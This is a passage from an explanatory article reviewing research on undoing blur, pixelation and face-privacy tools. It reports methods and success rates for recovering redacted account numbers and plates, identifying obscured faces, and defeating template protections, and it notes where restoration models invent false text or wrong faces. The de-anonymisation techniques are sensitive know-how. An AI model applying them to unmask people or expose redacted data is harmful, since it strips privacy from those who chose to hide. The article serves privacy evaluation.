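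Positive Security tested this by filming a letter with a phone and pixelating the bank account number on it. Software tracked the movement of the paper, and a short program aligned and overlaid the frames. Every digit became readable except one, which could have been a 1 or a 7. The same method gave two possible readings of part of a number plate in a German documentary, but the author could not check either without the original footage. A commercial AI upscaler, Topaz Video Enhance AI, made the account number no more readable, because it had to guess instead of using evidence from the video, as overlaying the frames does.

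Different camera shots of the same blurred object can also supply separate clues to its content. Positive Security describes a French television interview in which an entrepreneur tried to give away cryptocurrency by showing a QR code, but the station blurred the code. Two researchers combined fragments from several shots with the rules of QR codes and claimed the money after 16 hours of manual work.

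In 2025 the developer Jeff Geerling pixelated the contents of a folder window in a YouTube video and offered $50 to anyone who could read them. *It's easier than ever to de-censor videos* (Geerling, 2025) reports that three people succeeded in less than a day, using slightly different techniques. One of them, the GitHub user KoKuToru, cut the window out of each frame, lined up the copies and combined their pixels. The first attempt was blotchy because KoKuToru had selected the window by hand. A second attempt, with better alignment and more frames, was perfectly legible.

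Geerling had moved the window around on screen during the recording, and doubted that the attack would have worked otherwise. A window also keeps its exact shape as it moves, unlike a face or a passing car. TechSpot therefore went too far in concluding from the challenge that such tools can reveal hidden details in almost any censored video. KoKuToru's method, as Geerling describes it, recovers text from the frames and doesn't need a generative prior, although Geerling credits neural networks and AI help with programming for making the attack so quick. Geerling now covers sensitive areas with a solid colour.

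### Undoing blur on number plates and digits

The tools for still images work by guessing text. The reversal attack by Mahloujifar and colleagues instead adjusts individual pixels until the blurred result matches the redacted picture. This takes 5,000 steps in the examples shown.

Rounding makes it difficult to calculate each adjustment, because a small change to a pixel often leaves the rounded result unchanged, without showing whether the change helped. Mahloujifar and colleagues rewrote the blur function of PIL, a common Python image library, and kept its rounding. But their program calculates adjustments as if small changes still affected the rounded result.

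They tested the attack on 400 pictures of number plates, on house-number digits from Google Street View and on handwritten digits. Programs trained on sharp pictures read the characters before and after the attack. In a separate test, they trained a classifier directly on labelled obfuscated digits, a form of candidate matching. They couldn't do this for plates because they had too few labelled characters. The table shows the percentage of characters read correctly.

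| Obfuscation | Plates, before → after reversal | House numbers, before → after reversal | Handwritten digits, before → after reversal | House numbers, classifier | Handwritten digits, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 35 → 88 | 56.8 → 84.2 | 47.8 → 79.8 | 84.0 | 97.6 |
| Heavier blur | 26 → 60 | 29.6 → 55.4 | 12.9 → 58.8 | 72.0 | 95.8 |
| 4 × 4 pixelation | 24.6 → 24.6 | 25.9 → 25.9 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 55.1 | 83.5 |
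| 4 × 4 with added noise | 24.5 → 24.5 | 21.1 → 25.9 | 28.3 → 23.8 | 49.2 | 80.9 |
| 2 × 2 pixelation | 23.0 → 23.0 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 14.7 → 14.7 | 23.8 | 51.2 |
| One flat colour | 22.0 → 22.0 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The plate reader scored 22% even when the whole plate was one flat colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect this is because its developers trained it on European plates, which have a fixed structure, so it can guess some characters without seeing them. The floor for house numbers is 19.6% because the digit 1 makes up that share of the standard test set, so a program that always answered "1" would score the same.

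The attack worked well against blur. If errors are independent, a program that reads each character with 88% accuracy would read a seven-character plate without any mistake about 41% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it would do so less than 3% of the time. Positive Security notes that partly correct readings can be useful too, since police may need only some of the characters if they know the make and colour of the car. The search doesn't use a generative prior, so any improvement in reading comes from information that the blur left in the file.

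But the blur on the plates was weak, with a radius of a fiftieth or a fortieth of the picture's diagonal. On a standard European plate, that is 11 to 13 millimetres, while the characters are about 75 millimetres tall. Hill and colleagues' program could still read sentences when the blur radius was nearly twice the font size, because the font was known and the program considered only text.

Against pixelation, the reversal attack achieved almost nothing, as expected, because pixelating a mosaic again gives the same mosaic. Some information did survive, since the classifier read 55.1% of digits on house numbers pixelated to 4 × 4, compared with 25.9% for the program trained on sharp digits. Handwritten digits on a plain background were much easier, at 83.5%. On house numbers pixelated to 2 × 2 with added noise, the classifier scored 12.9%, which is worse than always answering "1", so a more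 carefully trained one might do better on the other tests too.

Mahloujifar and colleagues recommend pixelation as a safer alternative to blur, whereas Hill and colleagues reject both for text. The 2025 paper attributes Hill's success partly to finer mosaics, but Hill's were often coarser relative to the size of a character. A 4 × 4 mosaic of a single digit has 16 blocks, while a block as large as the font size can cover a whole character. On plates, "4 × 4" means 16 blocks for the entire plate, so each block is nearly two characters wide on a seven-character plate. That is coarse, but the 24.6% result covers only the reversal attack and doesn't show how well plates would withstand candidate matching. Plates are suited to candidate matching because they have standard fonts and few possible characters.

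None of these scores is for faces. Mahloujifar and colleagues ran the reversal attack on blurred photographs of people from a research collection and published some of the results, but for ethical reasons they did not measure whether anyone could recognise the people.

### Recovered text and invented text

Restoration models can also recover text from small pictures. Windows stores small preview images (thumbnails) of Word documents, and these can survive after someone deletes the document. In *Forensic Text Recovery from Document Thumbnails Using Text-Aware U-Net*, Dhabuwala and Xu (October 2026) trained a neural network to make such thumbnails readable. They used 1,000 artificial examples, keeping 30% for testing, with text written by GPT-4 and then shrunk, blurred and compressed like a real thumbnail.

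The network learned to match the pixels of the sharp page. Matching pixels alone can favour smooth images over legible ones, so Dhabuwala and Xu saved versions of the network during training and, when choosing among them, considered how well a text recognition program could read the output. They report recovering over 81% of characters. The one document they work through has the same score, with 400 corrections needed in 2,177 characters, so the reported figure may not be an average over the test set.

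All the training documents used the Aptos font. On other fonts, the restored pages resembled the originals much less, and Dhabuwala and Xu give no text score for those fonts. Even if the 81% accuracy holds more widely, it is less useful for recovering numbers than sentences. A reader can often repair a sentence in which one letter in five is wrong, but a ten-digit telephone number would be entirely correct only about 13% of the time, if errors are independent, and a wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one.

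Models that enlarge photographs make this problem worse by turning unclear marks into sharp letters. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 847 low-resolution photographs containing text, using a program that finds and reads words. The scores imply that, for every 100 words in the originals, the program read 22 correctly after ordinary enlargement and produced 10 wrong readings. After enlargement by TeReDiff, a diffusion model designed for pictures with text, it read 42 correctly but produced 37 wrong readings, nearly four times as many. On the smallest quarter of the text, only 15% of the readings were correct.

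To study false text in more detail, Hu and colleagues ran four diffusion models on photographs degraded in three ways. An AI model labelled between 73% and 88% of 271,226 pieces of text as hallucinated, depending on the combination of diffusion model and degradation. Those percentages overstate how often the diffusion models wrote false words, because the label also covers unreadable text.

Hu and colleagues then built a detector that flags likely false text while the diffusion model is still running. The program steers flagged areas towards an ordinary enlargement, leaving the text unclear. With this addition, TeReDiff still made about 42 of every 100 words legible, while wrong readings fell from 37 to 17. A restoration system can therefore leave text unclear where the evidence for a reading is weak, although only 60% to 65% of the areas this detector flagged contained hallucinated text.

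Part of the method rewards pictures that score well on automatic measures of visual quality. Increasing the weight of one such measure a hundredfold lowered the share of correct readings from about 70% to 54%. Sharp, plausible detail scores well on these measures whether or not it is true, which fits the theoretical result that greater realism can reduce accuracy. The photographs in these tests were of poor quality but not redacted. A user who gives such a model a pixelated name faces the same risk of a false reading, with even less evidence in the picture to prevent it.

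### Ready-made restoration tools on blurred previews

An experiment from November 2026 gave a much less alarming result for blur. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an image generator that gives paying customers clear pictures and trial users blurred previews. They ran four existing restoration programs on the previews to see whether trial users could get around the restriction.

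The best of them, the diffusion-based DiffBIR, raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the pixels match the clear picture, from 21.5 to 22.5 decibels. Shi and colleagues describe this as a 4.39% improvement, but percentages of decibels are misleading because the scale is logarithmic. The gain corresponds to about a fifth less squared error. Structural similarity rose by 1.76%, and two measures of how natural the pictures look improved by 17% and 27%. The restored pictures were still visibly blurred and lacked fine detail. Two of the other programs left the pictures slightly further from the originals than the blurred previews were.

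The contrast with the number plates is at least partly due to how much the attackers knew about the blur. Mahloujifar and colleagues had the exact blur code, while Shi and colleagues used general restoration programs without adapting them to the blur. In Shi and colleagues' system, a neural network produces the blurred preview directly, so an attacker would not have a simple formula to reverse. The experiments also used different pictures, blur strengths and measures, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to knowing the code.

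Shi and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read text or recognise a person in the restored previews. They also did not train a restoration program on pairs of previews and clear pictures, which would be a harder test of their protection.

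## Experiments on identifying blurred, pixelated and altered faces

Most experiments on hidden faces assume that an attacker has clear photographs of the people a picture might show, and measure how often a program picks the right person. The program cannot try every possible face, as it can with account numbers, but with these photographs it only has to choose among the candidates.

### Three ways to test a hidden face

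Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists for two photographs of one person and dissimilar lists for two different people. A common measure of the similarity between embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To identify someone, the user first enrols the candidates by storing the embedding of at least one photograph of each. The program then returns the candidate whose stored embedding is most similar to that of the new picture.

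The simplest test is to have a face recognition program compare a blurred face with clear photographs of the candidates. If the program fails, the blur may still be weak, because a program trained on clear photographs may misread a blurred face that contains plenty of information. In *Fantômas* (2022; final version 2024), Todt, Hanisch and Strufe call an attacker who relies on such a program unrealistic, because anyone can see that a face is blurred and prepare for it.

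In one form of candidate matching, the attacker prepares by blurring the candidates' photographs as well. The attacker can enrol the blurred copies in an existing face recognition program or, more thoroughly, train a recogniser on blurred faces so that it learns which differences between people survive the blur.

The attacker can also try to reverse the blur first with a restoration model, then give the result to an ordinary recogniser. The attacker can train the restoration model on any public collection of faces that they can blur in the same way, even if it doesn't include the person in the blurred picture.

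### Choosing among 40 or 530 people

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks directly on obfuscated faces from two photograph collections. The AT&T collection has ten greyscale pictures of each of 40 people, and they used eight per person for training and two for testing. From FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, they took 66,033 pictures of 530 people, converted them to greyscale, and kept ten per person for testing.

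They hid the faces with mosaics, with YouTube's face-blurring tool and with P3, a photo-sharing system that removes the largest values from a JPEG file and stores them separately in encrypted form. Mosaic block sizes are in pixels, and larger blocks hide more. A lower P3 threshold removes more. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's top-ranked answer was correct.

| Picture | AT&T, 40 people | FaceScrub, 530 people |
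|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Clear | 95.00 | 75.49 |
| Mosaic, blocks of 2 × 2 | 95.00 | 71.53 |
| Mosaic, blocks of 4 × 4 | 96.25 | 69.91 |
| Mosaic, blocks of 8 × 8 | 95.00 | 65.25 |
| Mosaic, blocks of 16 × 16 | 96.25 | 57.56 |
| YouTube blur | 57.75 | not tested |
| P3, threshold 20 | 97.50 | 40.02 |
| P3, threshold 1 | 83.75 | 17.42 |

The AT&T test has only 80 pictures, so the difference between 95.00% and 96.25% is a single picture. Even so, the network told 40 people apart as well from mosaics of about 6 by 7 blocks as from clear photographs. The FaceScrub result is stronger evidence because it covers far more people and pictures. On its coarsest mosaic, with 14 by 14 blocks, the network was about three quarters as accurate as on clear photographs, and the right name was among its five best guesses 72% of the time.

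McPherson and colleagues didn't know YouTube's blurring formula, so they made videos of the faces, had YouTube blur them and trained a network on the downloaded frames. They were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the blurred faces by eye. The network's first guess was right for 57.75% of the frames, and one of its first five guesses was right for 85.75%. Lawrence Saul, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out in Biometric Update's *Researchers train software to recognize pixelated faces* that an attack doesn't have to work 99.9% of the time to defeat privacy.

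The paper also reproduces a newspaper photograph of a police raid in which the officers' faces are covered by mosaics with blocks of about 12 by 12 pixels. McPherson and colleagues compare this with their 57% success rate on 16-pixel blocks, which they say hide more. But how much a mosaic hides depends on the number of blocks across the face. Their FaceScrub faces were 224 pixels wide. On a face 60 pixels wide, 12-pixel blocks would leave a 5-by-5 mosaic, much coarser than any in the FaceScrub test.

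### Reversing fifteen kinds of protection

In *Fantômas*, Todt and colleagues examined how often face recognition improves when the protection is reversed first. They tested fifteen protection methods on CelebA, another public collection of celebrity photographs. They took the 5,000 people with the most pictures (about 27 each) and used 4,500 to train restoration models, 300 for the test, and 200 to supply faces for methods that blend several people together. A random guess among 300 people is right 0.33% of the time.

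They kept their restoration model simple so that they could understand why reversal works. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then expands it again. Two convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, compress the picture, and two similar layers enlarge the result. A linear layer between the two pairs lets any part of the input affect any part of the output.

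The design reflects two processes that Todt and colleagues call reconstruction and inversion. Reconstruction uses regularities of faces to fill in what is missing. For example, the colour of one eye can usually be inferred from the colour of the other. Inversion undoes the operation itself, such as shuffling pieces of the picture. Without the linear layer, the model did much worse on shuffled pictures, because a piece may have moved across the entire image. The layer also helped with pixelation and with black bars over the eyes.

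The training rewarded restored pictures for resembling the clear ones, not for looking like the right person, but Todt and colleagues measured success by whether the person could be identified. They gave the restored faces to three existing recognition programs enrolled with clear photographs and compared the results with those for unrestored faces.

| Protection | Recognition after reversal |
|---|---|
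| Shuffled blocks or pixels | Almost as good as on clear photographs |
| Half the pixels turned grey (DP Snow) | Close to clear photographs |
| Gaussian blur, or a mosaic of 16 × 16 blocks | Better than without reversal, but below clear photographs |
| Colours sampled from a few pixels and interpolated (DP Samp) | Slightly better than without reversal |
| Face blended with nine others, or replaced by a synthetic one | At most 15% |

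Eleven of the fifteen methods were at least partly reversible. The four exceptions were two ways of blending faces and two generators of synthetic faces, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. Accuracy after reversal averaged 49.2% across all fifteen methods and the three recognition programs. Since the four exceptions scored 15% or less, the other eleven must have averaged more than 60%.

DP Snow protected faces poorly despite its mathematical privacy guarantee. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with grey, but at the setting in this test, about four of the eight pixels around each grey one are left unchanged. A program can therefore fill in each grey pixel with the average colour of those neighbours. The guarantee applies to telling apart two pictures that differ in one pixel, not pictures of two different people.

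For eye bars, synthetic faces and one of the blending methods, enrolling obscured copies of the candidates' photographs led to better identification than restoring the face. Todt and colleagues conclude that a recogniser does better with no information about part of a face than with wrongly reconstructed information. A plausible but false eye makes the restored face a weaker match for the right person.

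Todt and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker trains a model on the wrong obfuscation method. They blurred the test faces with a filter 29 pixels wide and trained separate models on narrower and wider blurs, random noise, DP Snow and pixelation. The model trained on the matching blur did best. Accuracy fell as the training blur became less similar, and it dropped sharply when the model was trained on a different method. The choice of training faces mattered much less. For most methods, models trained on computer-generated faces still worked well on photographs of real people.

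In *SEBA*, a later paper by the same researchers, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) tested blur, eye bars and DeepPrivacy on 100 people from CelebA. For all three, a recogniser adapted to hidden faces did better than reversal followed by ordinary recognition. The strongest blur and the largest eye bars reduced the adapted recogniser's accuracy to below 40%, and in some cases below 30%, but a random guess would be right only 1% of the time. DeepPrivacy's synthetic faces were easier to identify than faces under the strongest blur or the largest bars.

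The two studies differ partly because the *Fantômas* comparison enrolled hidden photographs in existing programs, while the *SEBA* method also retrains the recogniser on hidden faces. *SEBA* also selects people who remain easy to tell apart after their faces are hidden, so its results show the risk to people with distinctive faces and overstate the risk to an average person. An attacker can try both approaches and keep the better one.

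*GAN-Invert* reports high accuracy in reversing ten newer image-protection methods that use deep learning. It recovers the original pictures with a generative model trained on pairs of protected and original pictures.

### Faces that friends can still recognise

Some privacy tools leave a face looking almost normal, for people who want friends to recognise them on social media but don't want a company to collect their photographs for a face search engine. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attacked four such tools. TIP-IM and Protego add faint patterns that mislead recognition software. PerceptFace generates a face that looks much the same to people but that software identifies as someone else, and WDP alters the face with a diffusion model.

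The attack starts with two identical copies of a recognition program, called the teacher and the student. The teacher stays fixed and computes embeddings of clear photographs. The student receives the altered versions, and training adjusts it until its embeddings match the teacher's. Guo and colleagues use two photographs of each person, x₀ and x₁, and minimise

L = 1 − ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(s(A(xᵢ)), t(xⱼ))

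A is the alteration, s is the student, t is the teacher, and i and j are each 0 or 1. The sum compares each altered photograph with both clear ones. If it compared each only with its own original, the student could score well by copying the pose and lighting, which don't help to find other photographs of the same person. A second training term keeps the student accurate on unaltered faces.

Guo and colleagues trained the student on 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people and tested it on 192 others. For each, it had to find another photograph of the same person among 107,676, with either the search photograph or its match altered. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the right photograph came first.

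| Tool | Ordinary recogniser | Reversal first | Retrained recogniser (FaceLinkGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1 | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| Protego | 2.6 | 54.2 | 88.0 |
| PerceptFace | 3.6 | 25.5 | 82.3 |
| WDP | 0.5 | 3.1 | 48.4 |

All four tools seem to work against an ordinary recogniser, but even the best of them fails about half the time against a retrained one. A random guess would identify the right person about once in 108,000 tries. The candidate lists are also far longer than in the older experiments, and the retrained recogniser had never been trained on altered pictures of the people it identified.

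Two altered photographs of one person can be easy to link even without an attack. An ordinary face recogniser matched pairs of photographs altered by PerceptFace 91.7% of the time. PerceptFace changes a person's face in much the same way each time, so the altered face works like a fixed pseudonym. A search company could collect all the photographs under that pseudonym, and linking one of them to an unaltered photograph would then identify the person in all of them.

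These tools have a problem that better engineering may not solve. If friends can tell Ann's altered photographs from Ben's by the face alone, the two sets must differ in some way that depends on who is in them, so an ideal observer could also tell them apart. The protection therefore works only as long as software cannot learn the differences that friends use. Guo and colleagues argue that people and software rely on largely the same features, and the results for all four tools support this. They accept that their evidence doesn't prove that no tool could ever keep faces recognizable to people but not to software.

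The argument applies only if friends recognise the face itself, rather than a coat, a dog or the name on the account. Friends may also have seen the face for years, whereas a search engine may have only a few photographs of it, so some faces that friends recognise could still be difficult for software to identify.

Guo and colleagues also attacked systems that let an organization such as a bank check a customer's face without seeing it. The customer's device sends a scrambled version of the photograph, called a template. In the attack, a student network recovers the embedding from the template, and Arc2Face, a diffusion model, draws a new face from it. Amazon's face comparison service accepted between 74.9% and 99.6% of these faces as matching the original photograph, depending on the system. In a harder test, which compared them with a different photograph of the same person, it accepted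 between 41.9% and 89.0%. Faces drawn from the embeddings of clear photographs passed that test 92.6% of the time.

The lowest figures are for DecoyFace, which mixes another person's face into the template. The network that Guo and colleagues trained to restore the picture produced the decoy's face, and Amazon's service never accepted it as the customer. But the template still contained the customer's identity, because the bank needs it to recognise them, so anyone who looked only at the restored picture would have wrongly concluded that the protection had worked.

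### Why recognition can succeed where reconstruction fails

Mahloujifar and colleagues found that their reversal attack gained nothing against pixelation. This seems to conflict with *Fantômas*, which lists pixelation among the reversible methods, and with the results of McPherson and colleagues, who identified more than half of 530 people from mosaics.

The two studies conflict partly because they mean different things by reversal. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for the original pixels, which pixelation had averaged away. Todt and colleagues call a method reversible if restoring the faces helps a recogniser to identify people. A restored face can pass this test with the wrong skin texture and eyelashes if the shape of the hairline or the distance between the eyes is close enough. Todt and colleagues' model had also learned from thousands of other people how such features look after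 pixelation, whereas the pixel search used no knowledge of faces.

Identifying someone also takes far less information than restoring their picture. The coarsest FaceScrub mosaic holds at most 1,568 bits, but choosing one of 530 people takes only about 9 bits, so a small part of the information left in the mosaic may be enough. If one candidate has a dark beard and another doesn't, the lower blocks may distinguish them even if the shape of the chin is lost.

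Once the program has chosen a name, the attacker doesn't need a restored image because they can look at a clear photograph of that person. The same mosaic is much less useful if the attacker has no photograph of the person. A restoration model then has to invent features that the mosaic doesn't show, such as the chin, though the beard may still be visible.

The mosaics also differed in coarseness. Number plates in *Privacy Blur* had as few as 4 or 16 blocks each, while faces had 256 blocks in *Fantômas* and 196 in the coarsest FaceScrub test. The face experiments show that software can identify a face that people can't recognise. They don't show how well it can do this from a 4 by 4 mosaic, so they don't justify the claim that pixelation never protects a face.

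### Lists, celebrities and good photographs

Most of these tests use a closed list, meaning the person in the picture is always one of the candidates. A program that must choose a name will choose a wrong one when the right person is missing. Suppose an attacker runs McPherson and colleagues' network on pixelated photographs, half of which show people who are not among the 530 on its list. If the network correctly names 57.56% of the people on the list, only about 29% of all its answers are correct. A program could refuse to answer when the best match is weak, but then it would also miss some people who are on the list.

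A closed list is more realistic for some attackers than for others. A social network knows who a user's friends are and has photographs of them, but a stranger with a photograph of a street protest has no such list. In tests on celebrity faces, *Evaluating Image Obfuscation under DL-Assisted Privacy Attacks* also found that the risk of identifying a blurred face grows with the attacker's background knowledge.

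The attacks also differ in what they require to add a new person. McPherson and colleagues' network has one output per candidate, so adding someone requires retraining it with many photographs of that person. The network trained on FaceScrub used about 115 photographs per person. The attacks in *Fantômas* and *FaceLinkGen* are trained on other people and then need only one clear photograph to add a candidate, although more photographs help. This makes them more practical against private individuals.

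Nearly all the photographs in these experiments show celebrities, because researchers can collect many pictures of them online. That probably makes the tests easier. The photograph to be identified may come from the same event as a photograph used to identify it, with the same hairstyle, make-up and lighting. Guo and colleagues also note that the same people often appear in more than one public face collection. An existing recogniser's original training may therefore have included clear photographs of a test subject, which is less likely for somebody who rarely appears online.

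Picture quality also affects how often faces can be identified. Todt and colleagues used clear, high-quality faces in *Fantômas*, reasoning that a method which protects those will also protect poorer pictures. This is a sensible way to test a protection, but the success rates don't carry over to a small, badly lit face in the background of a street scene, which has lost detail before anyone blurs it.

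On the other hand, the experiments use single photographs, which reveal less than video, and mostly small, simple networks. Both Todt and colleagues and McPherson and colleagues expected better models to improve the results.

### The same tool can pass one test and fail another

There is still no standard way to measure how well a tool hides a face. In *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on hiding identity in face pictures and found more than 60 datasets and 20 measures in use. Researchers who wanted to preserve facial expressions tested their tools on one dataset, and those who wanted to preserve age used another, so nobody could compare the results.

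Wei and colleagues ran twelve tools on the same 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people. They measured privacy by the distance between the embeddings of the original x and the altered picture x̂:

P = ½ (1 − cos(R(x), R(x̂)))

R is a recognition program, and the researchers averaged the results from three such programs. P is 0 if the program detects no difference between the two pictures. They also measured how often altering a face stopped the programs from matching it to the original, at a setting that wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers. Three tools prevented a match for 93% to 96% of faces, seven for at most 27%, and two for none.

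A higher P didn't always mean better protection. WDP, which Wei and colleagues call WeakenDiff, scored 0.22 but prevented a match for fewer than 1% of faces. Two simpler tools scored about 0.12 and prevented a match for 8%. Moving an embedding further from the original helps only if the distance passes the threshold at which the program stops reporting a match.

The results for WDP also seem to conflict with those in *FaceLinkGen*, where an ordinary recogniser found the right person in only 0.5% of searches, but the two tests measured different things. Wei and colleagues compared an altered picture with its original, which has the same pose and lighting. Guo and colleagues looked for a different photograph of the person and counted a success only if it ranked above more than 100,000 others. At the setting Wei and colleagues used, about 108 strangers in a collection of that size would also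 count as matches. WDP therefore does little to hide which photograph an altered picture came from, but it can keep a search engine that hasn't been adapted to it from finding the person's other photographs.

Combining several measures into one score can also hide a tool's failure to protect privacy. Wei and colleagues scored twelve tools on privacy, picture quality and three kinds of usefulness, such as whether software can still read the person's age or pulse. Adv-Makeup, which adds make-up around the eyes, had the highest simple average even though it hid nobody's identity, because it barely changed the pictures. Wei and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one score is close to zero, and this puts Adv-Makeup last.

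An attacker's skill can change a result just as much. The developers of MinusFace, one of the template systems that Guo and colleagues attacked, had reported that a restoration network could not recover the faces. Guo and colleagues trained the same type of network with the original settings, and the commercial service Face++ accepted none of its restored faces. After they added a normalisation step and switched to a different training algorithm, Face++ accepted 99.8%, even though the protection was the same.

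TIP-IM ranked first by harmonic mean among the twelve tools Wei and colleagues compared, and it was one of the three that prevented most matches. But their recognisers had not been trained on altered faces. In *FaceLinkGen*, the retrained recogniser linked TIP-IM's pictures to the right person 89.6% of the time, and reversing the tool's faint pattern first raised that to 96.9%.

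## Experiments on whether a restored face shows the right person

Todt and colleagues trained each of their restoration models to undo one kind of protection. Someone who just wants to sharpen a face is more likely to use a general restoration model, which is trained to turn any poor photograph into a convincing picture. Such a model may produce a sharp, natural-looking face that belongs to a different person or to no real person.

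### PULSE and the picture of Obama

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), from Duke University, made this problem famous. The program enlarged face pictures from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each original pixel with 4,096 new ones. It searched for a single realistic face that fit the small picture, whereas earlier programs minimised the average error and returned blurred faces.

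It used StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers z into a face G(z). For a small picture y, PULSE looked for a list that satisfies

‖D(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ ε

Here D shrinks the face to the size of y, and ε is a small tolerance. The program started from a random list, then repeated three steps 100 times in about five seconds: it shrank the resulting face, compared it with y and adjusted the list. Treated as a vector, a list of 512 random numbers nearly always has a length close to √512, so Menon and colleagues kept the search near that length, where StyleGAN produces realistic faces.

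A different starting list usually led to a different face. Menon and colleagues published sets of portraits of clearly different people that all shrink to the same small picture. The university's announcement, Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020), was less clear about this, saying that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person".

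In June 2020 somebody put a pixelated picture of Barack Obama through Face Depixelizer, an online tool based on PULSE, and got back a picture of a white man. The pixelated picture was still recognisable as Obama, according to Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*, so it was more useful for identifying him than the sharp one. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that the tool also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white.

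Menon and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black. The same average colour in a mosaic can come from dark skin in bright light or from paler skin in shade. If a mosaic fitted white and Black faces equally well, a model that picked at random from StyleGAN's output would return a white face about seven times as often as a Black one.

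The PULSE researchers also checked whether PULSE failed more often on some groups. It found a matching face for 79.2% of pictures of Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino people, which doesn't explain a preference for white faces. They wrote that starting the search from many different lists of numbers made no difference either. But the artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that the same StyleGAN model produced more non-white faces from the pixelated photo of Obama when he used a different search method, so PULSE's search may have added to the bias.

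A more balanced training set would probably have made the restored faces more varied, but PULSE still could not have determined which of them was Obama. Klingemann thought that "probably millions of possible faces" would reduce to the same pixels, which is an example of the null-space problem.

### Measuring identity drift

Researchers call the difference between the restored person and the real one identity drift. To measure it, they damage a clear photograph, restore it, and compute the cosine similarity between a face recogniser's embeddings of the result and the original, which is usually close to 0 for strangers. Some researchers also report verification accuracy, here the share of restored faces that the recogniser accepts as the right person at a fixed threshold.

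*LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own model with four others on CelebA-Test, a set of 3,000 celebrity faces. The damage was moderate and included shrinking by a factor of four, which reduces a 512-pixel side to 128 pixels. The threshold was 0.6. The last column gives MUSIQ, an automatic score of how good a picture looks, for the same test set.

| Model | Similarity to the true photograph | Accepted as the right person (%) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
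|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 0.722 | 95.3 | 59.4 |
| LAFR | 0.686 | 91.8 | 70.0 |
| PiSA-SR | 0.638 | 87.2 | 75.1 |
| DiffBIR | 0.611 | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| OSEDiff | 0.541 | 77.6 | 70.0 |

Even at this level of damage, between about 5% and more than 20% of faces failed the check. Heavier damage makes the results worse. *FaceMe* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used blur up to three times as wide as the widest that Li and colleagues used in training, and shrank pictures by factors of up to 16. GFPGAN scored only 0.546 in that test, although the test photographs were also different. Li and colleagues report that their model returns "a generic face" when strong blur is combined with very heavy JPEG compression.

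GFPGAN leads the table, but its developers trained it to score well on ArcFace, the recogniser that Li and colleagues used for the test. When Li and colleagues trained their own model with ArcFace, its ArcFace identity score improved, but the pixels and the positions of facial features became less accurate. They call this "metric leakage" and did not use ArcFace to train their final model.

*HonestFace* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also receives clear photographs of the person. On artificially damaged pictures of 100 celebrities, the average angle between the embeddings of the restored and true faces was 26.1 degrees for HonestFace, 30.6 for FaceMe and 46.2 for an older method, PGDiff. Those angles correspond to cosines of about 0.90, 0.86 and 0.69. The same caveat applies to these results, because ArcFace was used in both HonestFace's training and the test.

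HonestFace also collected more than 9,000 real photographs of over 400 celebrities, including poor ones taken at concerts, but reports only picture quality for them. The poor concert photographs have no sharp originals to compare with, but the collection includes clear photographs of the same people, which would have allowed an approximate identity check.

### Why quality scores miss a wrong face

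In Li and colleagues' table, GFPGAN has the best identity scores but the lowest MUSIQ score. PiSA-SR has the best MUSIQ score, yet the recogniser rejected about one in eight of its faces. MUSIQ is computed from the finished picture alone, so a sharp photograph of a stranger would get a high score. On NIQE, which also uses only the finished picture, PULSE's faces scored better than real photographs (2.47 against 3.90; lower is better).

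Scores that compare the result with the original pixel by pixel aren't much better at measuring whether a restored face shows the right person. The features that distinguish two similar people take up far fewer pixels than skin, hair and background. According to Li and colleagues, a restoration that keeps the person's identity and one that loses it have almost the same pixel error.

Identity accuracy and pixel accuracy can conflict. *IConFace* (Niu, Zhang and Qing, 2026) compared six models on severely damaged faces, giving each model other photographs of the person. The paper's own model had the highest similarity to the true face, at 0.721, but the lowest peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, at 18.4 decibels. The model with the highest ratio, 21.4 decibels, reached a similarity of only 0.534.

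*Hallucination Score* (2025) found a related problem in enlarged photographs in general, where higher MUSIQ scores tended to go with slightly more invented detail (a correlation of 0.23). GPT-4o rated the invented detail in about 3,000 pictures, after a smaller test in which its ratings differed from the human average about as much as individual people's did. The ratings penalise details that look out of place, so they might miss a natural-looking face of the wrong person.

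Competitions can reward this kind of error unless the organisers check for it. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked teams by picture quality but first required their restored faces to pass an identity test. One team's quality score would have placed it fifth of ten, but it failed the identity test on 82 of 450 pictures, when the limit was 10.

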